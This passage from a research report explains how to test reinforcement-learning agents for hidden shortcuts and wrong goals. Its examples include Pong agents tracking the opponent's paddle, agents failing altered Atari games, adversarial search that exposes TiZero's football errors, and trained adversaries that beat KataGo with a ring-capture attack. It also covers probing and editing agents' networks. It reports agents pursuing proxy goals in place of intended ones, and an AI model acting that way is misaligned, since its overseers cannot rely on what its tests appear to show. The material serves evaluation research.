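A low score on a changed level can mean that the agent has the wrong goal or that it can no longer act competently. To tell these apart, the tester scores each episode with both the designer's reward and a reward for the suspected proxy goal. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Mouse | Reaches cheese, usual mazes | Reaches cheese, cheese moved | Reaches corner, cheese moved |
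|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | 95% | 94% | 10% |
| Seeks the corner | 95% | 8% | 95% |
| Gets lost when the cheese moves | 95% | 12% | 11% |
| Moves at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The true-goal score barely separates the corner-seeking mouse from the lost one, but the proxy score does, because only the corner-seeker still reaches the corner reliably. The random mouse provides a baseline for how often a mouse reaches either place by luck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents this way by counting visits to the corner and the dish.

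The tester should leave out mazes where the route to the corner passes the cheese, since an agent pursuing either goal would score well there. The tester also has to guess the proxy. A low score on one candidate doesn't rule out another, and a high score may fit several candidates. In CoinRun, "reach the end of the level" looked right until the researchers made the end wall permeable.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

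Pong is a video game of table tennis. The agent moves a paddle up and down to return the ball, and the game's program controls the opposing paddle. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

The opponent always moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents exploit this. An agent can position its own paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball and still win the ordinary game.

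The researchers came across the shortcut while building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. People can't read the decisions of agents with ordinary image-processing networks in this way, so the researchers tested those agents on two altered games. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball and starts again after the agent hits the ball back. An ordinary agent failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden.

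Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly. These maps show that a region matters but not how the network uses it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's vertical position. It may still use the ball for something else, such as timing, which would explain why the maps highlight it.

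Atrey and colleagues had found a similar problem in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps of a trained agent highlighted a gap in the bricks, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that agents learn to aim the ball through such gaps. When they moved the gap to the other side of the screen, the maps did not highlight it in the same way. They also reviewed 46 map-based claims about agents and found that only 3 had additional or more direct experimental support.

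In LazyEnemy, the average score of agents trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15. Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms, and agents trained with five of them went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which collects experience on many machines at once, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. IMPALA's agents were weaker in the ordinary game, scoring 9, but they still scored 6 against the lazy opponent, a difference small enough to be chance.

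An agent's input also affects what it relies on. Delfosse and colleagues repaired their readable agents by removing the opponent's position from the distances the agents could use, which forced them to rely on the ball. Blüml and colleagues tested two kinds of PPO agent that saw masked images of the objects instead of the full screen. These scored 18 and 19 in the ordinary game and 12 in LazyEnemy. They had trained for a fifth as long as the ordinary PPO agents, but shorter training is unlikely to explain their LazyEnemy score, because PPO agents in another study trained for even less time and fell to −12.6.

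### Easier games, lower scores

That other study, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), introduced 50 variants of 16 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers alter the console's memory while the game runs. To make the lazy opponent, they overwrite its position with the previous one whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Pong stores the opponent's position in two memory cells, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game ignores the change and restores the value at the next step.

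By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variants of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues compared agents with people on 15 games and one variant of each. They chose most of the variants to be as easy as the original or easier. The table shows average scores for six of the 15 games, first on the original and then on the variant.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
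| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Stopping the traffic makes this trivial for a person, but PPO agents lost about three-quarters of their score. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Even IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15 games.

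These losses are relative to an agent that acts at random. If M is a player's score and R is the random agent's score on the same version of the game,

performance change = ((M − R on the variant) − (M − R on the original)) / |M − R on the original|

A random agent scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. When the opponent is lazy, the PPO agent's lead over the random agent shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6 (−85 per cent), while people's lead grows from 5.4 points to 8.4 (+55 per cent). These percentages measure adaptation rather than skill. People lost badly in both versions and scored only about three points more than the PPO agent against the lazy opponent.

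The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The researchers analysed results from 128 people who were not expert players. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variant for 15. They could keep learning while they played the variant, but the agents could not. At least one instruction page also told the players what had changed ("All cars are stopped"). The results are good evidence that most of the variants are not harder for people, but people and agents were not tested on equal terms. The paper's title is also broader than its claim, because the paper defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks like these.

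The Kangaroo result should be interpreted differently. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching the monkeys that attack her. Removing the monkeys removes those points, so the score must fall somewhat. The score of zero shows that the agents also failed to reach the joey or collect the fruit on the way. But an agent that fights monkeys because fighting earns more points is maximising the reward it was given, so the fault lies at least partly in the reward. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also measured how often agents completed the level, which is the intended goal. After they adjusted the reward and inputs of their readable agents, those agents completed it every time.

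In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as editable code, so testers can also change things the original games do not keep in memory, such as a ladder's position. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games performed worse on most of the variants, including simplified ones. The researchers warn that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes a drop in performance ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately, and separating simplified variants from harder ones.

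### Shortcut or poor adaptation?

A lower score in a changed environment may only mean that the agent adapts poorly to anything new. Blüml and colleagues accept that this is a problem for tests that make a task harder, so they use simplified games instead. They argue that if an agent fails on a variant that people find no harder, it never learned the task properly. However, a change that people find easy could still be hard for a network.

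One way to check is to train a new agent on the variant with the same network and algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues did this in *HackAtari* with PPO agents. The first two columns of figures are for agents trained on the original game.

| Variant | Original game | Variant | Variant, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
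| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

Agents that trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so it is not too difficult. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is not too difficult either, and the original agents had probably memorised a route around the old one. In Kangaroo, agents scored zero even after training on the variant, so this control gives no evidence that the original agents relied on a shortcut. The agents trained on the variant may never have found a reward to learn from. Agents trained on Donkey Kong without its barrels also scored zero.

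This control rules out the possibility that the variant is too hard to learn, but the agent may still be failing because any unfamiliar sight confuses it. Hiding the opponent throughout training, as in the repaired Pong agents, doesn't separate reliance on the opponent from confusion either, because an agent that can't see the opponent can't be guided or confused by it.

To distinguish a shortcut from general confusion, a tester can make a second change that is just as unfamiliar but leaves the suspected cue working. In Pong, the opponent could stand still while the ball travels towards it and follow the ball normally while the ball travels towards the agent. This is as strange as LazyEnemy, but the opponent's height is still a good guide when the agent needs it. The tester would measure the share of approaching balls that the agent returns, because an opponent that misses so often would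 distort the score. If the agent copes with this version but fails in LazyEnemy, reliance on the cue is the likely cause. If it fails in both, it probably adapts poorly to unfamiliar behaviour in general.

In Breakout, turning all the bricks red changes a large part of the screen, but PPO agents scored 413, slightly more than their usual 391. Turning the much smaller paddle and ball red cut the score to 4. The agents therefore relied on how the paddle and ball normally look, rather than reacting to red objects in general. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls for the size of the change more carefully. It recolours either the bricks or the region above them (the score display and wall), which covers a similar number of pixels.

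As a further check, the tester can use the proxy score in LazyEnemy to record whether the agent's paddle goes to the opponent's height or just wanders. Repeating this with the opponent stopped at several heights would show whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent's.

Training fresh agents for every variant used to be slow. In *JAXtari*, PPO finishes 100 million steps from screen images in under an hour on a single GPU, so a tester can run this control for many changes.

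### Traffic at night and misplaced door handles

An earlier benchmark, *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023), changes how features occur together instead of adding or removing objects. It has eight simulated tasks, four in driving and four in robot manipulation. In one driving task, traffic is heavy by day and light at night during training, and the test breaks that link. Brightness and traffic go together because of the sun and people's daily activity, which the agent usually doesn't observe, and neither causes the other.

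In four of the tasks, the false correlation links something relevant to something irrelevant, such as traffic to brightness, which the researchers call a distraction. In the other four, which they call composition tasks, it links two relevant things. For instance, a robot that opens doors trains with the handle's position tied to the door's position and must then handle new combinations, so it can't succeed by learning to ignore either position.

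The table compares soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with the researchers' method, RSC-SAC. A score of 1 equals SAC's average reward under the training conditions, which the researchers call nominal.

| Task | Correlation | SAC, nominal | SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, nominal | RSC-SAC, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Distraction | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
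| Lift | Distraction | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Distraction | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Composition | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Composition | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Composition | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Door | Composition | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

SAC's average falls from 1 to 0.40 under the shifted conditions. On five of the tasks, RSC-SAC does as well under those conditions as SAC did in training. On Wipe, Stack and Door, part of SAC's drop could still come from the shift making the task harder.

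RSC-SAC breaks correlations during training. It replaces the value of one feature in a recorded situation with the value from another situation that is similar except for a large difference in that feature. For example, a busy daytime road might become a quiet daytime road. A learned model then predicts the reward and what happens next, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience. The method worked well when 20 to 70 per cent of the data were altered, but did badly in every test above 80 per cent. The researchers tested it only with short lists of numbers as input, not images.

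Methods that protect an agent against small random disturbances were no substitute. Adding Gaussian noise in training reduced the shifted score on Crossing from 0.81 to 0.47. Noise slightly alters each feature of a busy daytime road but is unlikely to turn it into a quiet one, so a tester who only adds noise would also miss these failures.

### How many levels does a test need?

If an agent fails on a share f of the generator's levels, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n random levels is

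1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an agent fails on 1 level in 1,000, a tester needs about 2,995 levels (n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such level. This is close to 3/f, where f is the fraction of levels on which the agent fails, which gives 3,000. The chance is only 23 per cent with 256 levels and 63 per cent with 1,000. If the agent fails on only half of its attempts at those levels, the tester needs about 6,000 levels to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

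By the same calculation, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random levels from a generator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate on that generator's levels is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound doesn't apply to a different mix of levels.

A tester can also see a revealing failure without recognising it. An agent that gets lost in 2 per cent of mazes will fail in about 60 of 3,000, and one extra failure with an unusual cause will not stand out in the average. To find it, the tester has to look at the failures individually or score the agent on the proxy goal.

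If the generator never makes a level that exposes the failure, f is zero and no number of levels is enough. A million CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would not reveal that an agent ignores coins. But if a mouse goes to the corner every time, a single suitable maze with the cheese elsewhere will expose the failure, and 20 such mazes would make bad luck an unlikely explanation.

Even when a level contains a situation that would reveal what an agent relies on, the agent may never reach it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an environment where only a long sequence of correct moves leads to the place where a false cue fails. With two possible actions at each step, an agent acting randomly has roughly a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of completing a sequence of n moves. For 20 moves, that is about one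 episode in a million, so a tester would need around 3 million random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of getting there at least once. A tester who knows the sequence can get there in one episode, or can start the agent there if the simulator allows it.

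## Can automated search find failures that fixed tests miss?

The methods that build automatic curricula can also test a finished agent. The tester chooses a score that measures failure and freezes the agent so that it stops learning. A program then generates a level or an opponent, lets the agent play, and keeps that level or opponent if the agent did badly enough. It bases new levels or opponents on the ones it has kept.

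Suppose a mouse fails only when the cheese lies deep in a long dead end, which is rare in random mazes. A search could start from a maze where the mouse is slow but succeeds, move the cheese one square at a time, and keep every change that slows the mouse further, until the mouse fails. The search is no better than guessing if it has no near-failures to guide it, as when the mouse does perfectly in every maze but one.

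A search that keeps only the worst level may also find the same failure again and again. Some methods therefore sort levels into categories and keep the worst level in each.

### Scoring a failure

Low return is a poor score for both a tester and a teacher because the search would wall off the cheese, so that no agent could reach it.

Regret avoids this, but a tester usually doesn't know the best possible return. As PAIRED does with its antagonist, the tester can use a reference solution instead, meaning any policy that does better than the agent on the level in question:

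regret ≥ reference policy's return − agent's return

If a reference policy averages 0.7 on a level where the agent averages 0.2, the agent's regret there is at least 0.5, even if the reference policy is much worse than the agent overall. If no reference policy beats the agent on a level, the tester can't tell whether the level is impossible, the agent is playing well or all the policies share a fault.

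Some errors can be detected without a reference solution. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests a model that generates moves in a board game, where an illegal move is always wrong. One of its attackers picks the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions but does not directly target an error. A third picks legal moves at random as a baseline.

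### The bottom of a random sample

The simplest approach is to generate many levels and examine those where the agent does worst. Rutherford and colleagues proposed this because they consider the usual hand-designed test levels arbitrary. They sample 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and run the agent for 10 episodes on each. They then rerun the agent on the α per cent of levels where it did worst and report its average success rate in the rerun. This measure is a form of conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in the worst α per cent of cases.

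The second run matters because some levels reach the bottom of the list by bad luck. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of success on every level, its average score on the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of 10,000 levels would be only about 58 per cent in the first run. In the second run, its average on those levels would be about 90 per cent, because they are no harder than the rest.

In the Minigrid mazes, most training methods performed similarly on the hand-designed levels. On each method's own worst levels, agents trained by sampling for learnability did significantly better than the others, a difference the hand-designed levels had missed.

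This procedure still depends on random sampling to produce the bad levels, so it will usually miss very rare failures.

### Learning from weaker agents

A program could learn to predict which levels cause failure and test those first, but a good agent fails so rarely that it provides hardly any examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail much more often. It estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions. A prediction takes far less computation than running an episode, so the tester can screen many starting conditions and run the final agent only on those with the highest predicted chance of failure.

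They tested the method on simulated driving and a humanoid robot. In driving, it needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find failures, and with the humanoid, 3,100 times fewer. At the humanoid ratio, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes of random testing would take about 32 episodes to find. DeepMind (2019) reported that such methods could find failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed.

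The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails, provided the tester corrects for having chosen suspicious cases. Suppose the predictor flags 1 per cent of roads, and the tester runs 500 episodes on flagged roads and 500 on the rest. The agent crashes in 40 of the first group and none of the second. The estimated crash rate is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.08%. A thousand random episodes would produce about one crash, too few for a useful estimate.

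However, 500 crash-free episodes on unflagged roads rule out only crash rates above about 0.6 per cent on those roads, several times the estimate of 0.08 per cent. If the predictor has missed a kind of failure, the true rate could be much higher than estimated.

The predictor is likely to miss failures that weaker versions of the agent didn't have. In the Frozen T-Maze, for instance, agents stopped using the signal only later in training, so a predictor trained on earlier versions would have had few examples of this failure.

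### A map of football mistakes

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for many different failures at once. They used their method, MADRID, to test TiZero, the strongest available system for a simulated game of 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, using a hand-made curriculum and games against itself.

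A level in this search is a starting position for the ball and 20 players (the goalkeepers stay near their goals). MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups levels by the cell where the ball starts. It also uses 51 reference policies, of which 48 are versions of TiZero saved during training and three are simple bots that come with the game. The archive can hold one level for each combination of cell and reference policy, or up to 160 × 51 = 8,160 levels.

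At each step, MADRID picks a stored level and its reference policy, then moves the ball and the players by small random amounts. The reference policy plays against TiZero on the new level, and TiZero plays against itself on the same level. A goal for the side under test counts 1, a goal against it counts −1, and no goal counts 0. The estimated regret is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's result from the same side, averaged over four repetitions. MADRID stores the new level if its place in the archive is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

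On purely random levels, the average estimate was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference policies. A second baseline kept an archive but filled it with new random levels instead of altering stored ones. It matched MADRID early on but then fell behind, so altering stored levels helped. In about 90 per cent of the levels MADRID produced, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time, although each episode lasted only 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full game.

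Four repetitions give a noisy estimate of regret, so an archive that keeps the highest of many such estimates will tend to overstate regret. The second run that Rutherford and colleagues use would also correct this.

In the recorded games, TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, while the reference policies ran at the goal and scored. In some positions, TiZero shot into its own goal. Its players also always sprinted, and its defenders blocked opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who walked with the ball could get past three defenders. TiZero trained partly against itself, so its defenders may rarely have faced a slow opponent. MADRID doesn't test that explanation, but a tester could replay the level and change only the opponent's speed.

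### A blind spot in Go

Self-play is an automatic curriculum of opponents, since an agent that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play and became far stronger than any human player. In theory, an idealised version of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for opponents that could exploit KataGo.

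They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and, when it looked ahead, used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had its own curriculum, which started with an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that also searched further ahead.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could not change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

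They ran the search again against the protected program and found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

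This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches, and 4,096 per move is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. More search helped only somewhat. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

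The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Recent matches indicate that the blind spot is large. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), with a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can give the programs a nine-stone head start and still win by exploiting their weakness (凤凰网, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*).

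Manual testing found the misjudgement before automated search did. KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled testing several Go programs in about 2020 or 2021 and finding that they all misjudged such groups. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the misjudgement before the trained adversary used it to beat the program in nearly every game.

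### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design was at fault.

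The table shows how often new adversaries won. Most of the figures come from Tseng and colleagues, but the 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
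| Same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other attacks are all versions of the ring attack. They differ in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it.

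The defences reliably stopped the attacks they had trained on and increased the computing power needed to find new ones. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger.

The vision transformer also lost games, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. An opponent that evaluates positions exactly as the agent does is unlikely to build a ring that both of them misjudge, so the agent can keep a faulty rule for judging groups without losing games because of it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

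Replaying old failures is therefore a weak check on a repair, and the tester has to search again for failures in the repaired agent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test generator for language-model agents, automates this search by optimising its attacks against the agent's current defence.

### When a search finds nothing

A search program can find only the failures that its edits can produce. MADRID moved the ball and the players, so it could not have found a fault that appears only late in a long match. The search needs to be able to change more, and language models that write levels as code could help because they can alter rules as well as layouts. DiCode already writes new levels in response to an agent's results, and a tester could run the same loop with the agent frozen. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), extends MADRID's approach to a different class of system.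 If the test environment is a learned model, the tester should replay each failure in the original environment, because the search may have exploited an error in the model.

A wider search space is also harder to cover. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) defend fixed tests. They prove that a finite set of levels can capture an agent's general abilities if small changes to a level cause only small changes in performance. They also point out that searching for diverse levels takes a lot of computation and must be repeated whenever the agent changes.

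Their assumption is reasonable for something like the slope of a hill, but it can fail badly in cases such as Go, where a single stone can decide whether a group forms a ring. The finite set may also be enormous. A MADRID level has 42 coordinates, so dividing each into ten intervals would give 10⁴² combinations.

A search may miss a serious failure even within the space it can edit. One adversary trained against the nine-round defence stopped improving with a win rate of 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. That search alone might have suggested that the defence worked, but the final-round adversary won 42 per cent of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. Three of the earlier defended versions had also looked robust, but the final adversary beat them all, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

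A tester can make a negative result more informative by running several searches from different starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack after starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The tester can also try the search on an agent with a known fault. If the search can't find cases where a corner-seeking mouse runs to an empty corner, then finding no failures in another mouse is weak evidence that it has none. Neither step bounds the failure rate, so random testing remains useful alongside search.

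### Would the failure ever happen?

A search may arrange the players in a way that no real match would produce, and a failure there could matter little in practice. Counting such failures doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in use. If the tester knows how often each situation occurs in deployment, they can weight the results as in the driving example. They can also make small random changes to the level and see how often the agent still fails. If it fails in 90 of 100 variations, an ordinary match is more likely to come close enough to trigger the failure than if it fails in only one.

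How often a failure occurred in past use is a poor guide to how often it will occur when somebody gains from causing it. Players had used KataGo for years without exploiting its blind spot, but after the attack became public, other people used the attack to beat several of the top programs.

An unrealistic level can also reveal a rule that the agent follows in realistic ones. If a mouse runs past the cheese to an empty corner in a strangely shaped maze, the tester can move the cheese in an ordinary maze and see whether the mouse again runs past it to the corner.

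## What does inspecting the network reveal?

A search can find a level where an agent fails, but the level alone doesn't show what the agent was relying on. A tester with access to the network can also examine how it chooses actions. For the mouse in the maze, an importance map marks the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the cheese's position, from the network's internal activity. In an intervention, the tester changes that activity, for instance to represent the cheese as being somewhere else, and watches where the mouse goes. The designer can also replace the network with a policy that people can read, such as a short set of rules.

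### Importance maps in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a CoinRun agent that failed only about 1 level in 200. They asked how much each unit in a hidden layer contributed to the value function's prediction, V. If aᵢ is the activity of one unit and a is the activity of the whole layer, then

contribution of unit i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂aᵢ (αa) dα

The integral is the average effect of a small change in a unit as the whole layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level. The units' contributions add up to the prediction minus what the network would predict if the layer's activity were zero. The researchers then grouped the units into a few features, which mostly responded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

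These maps can explain particular mistakes. At one point, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

The maps are less helpful for deciding whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because every training level ended with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training does not favour either combination. A map of the value function also shows only what affects predicted return, which may differ from what affects the agent's actions. Importance maps of Pong agents looked just as sensible but did not reveal that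 the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

Hilton and colleagues checked their interpretation by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. The agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent before the edit, while its other failures hardly changed. The network was clearly using the feature. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the agent failed this way in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

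Inspection may work worst on agents that have memorised their levels. In a study by Hilton and colleagues, two researchers scored how interpretable the features were in agents trained on different numbers of levels. The average score was 20 per cent with 100 training levels and 84 per cent with 100,000. With 100 levels, the features picked out irrelevant background objects, and the predictions rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how long each level took. The scoring was subjective, and one network received 52.5 per cent from one researcher and 8.75 per cent from the other. Hilton's team considers the link between varied levels and readable features "highly unproven".

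### Reading a plan before the agent acts

Each map covers a single moment, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for an agent's plans for future moves in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its designers had not given it a model of the game's rules or a planning procedure.

The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three main layers. One probe used a square's 32 numbers from a single layer to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. With 32 inputs and five possible answers, each probe had only 160 weights, so it could do little calculation itself. A control probe of the same kind, trained on the board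 itself, did much worse, which suggests that the network had already computed most of the answer.

Taken together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as expected if the agent kept planning while it waited.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares success rates, in per cent, for the probe's vectors and for random vectors of similar size.

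| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors often worked too, and their results varied greatly between runs, so the 56 per cent success rate is less impressive than it would look without that comparison. The levels were also simple. The researchers made 25 of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them to make 200.

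### Information the network may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that it affects what the agent does. The classifier that identified training levels from a network's activity had this limitation, since some of the information it used may have served only to predict return.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on hard levels, using a network of the same design. The probe score in the table is an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe. The average effect is how often changing the activity changed the agent's behaviour to match. The best-case effect counts a success if any of the possible alternatives worked.

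| What the probe predicts | Probe score | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing the activations it read rarely changed which box the agent moved. This may be because the agent acts on its planned box movements, from which the next box can be worked out.

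A failed intervention does not prove that the network ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activity at only one square at a time, and the rest of the network still held contradictory information. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, supports this caution. It examined each of the network's 96 channels, which are grids with one number for each square. Many could be read without a probe, because high activity at a square meant that a box or the agent would leave it in a particular direction. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. The researchers think even the higher figure is an underestimate, because these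 channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The agent's planned movements therefore affected its behaviour more than the first experiment suggested.

The researchers also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The drop was 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels, including 21 that they could not interpret.

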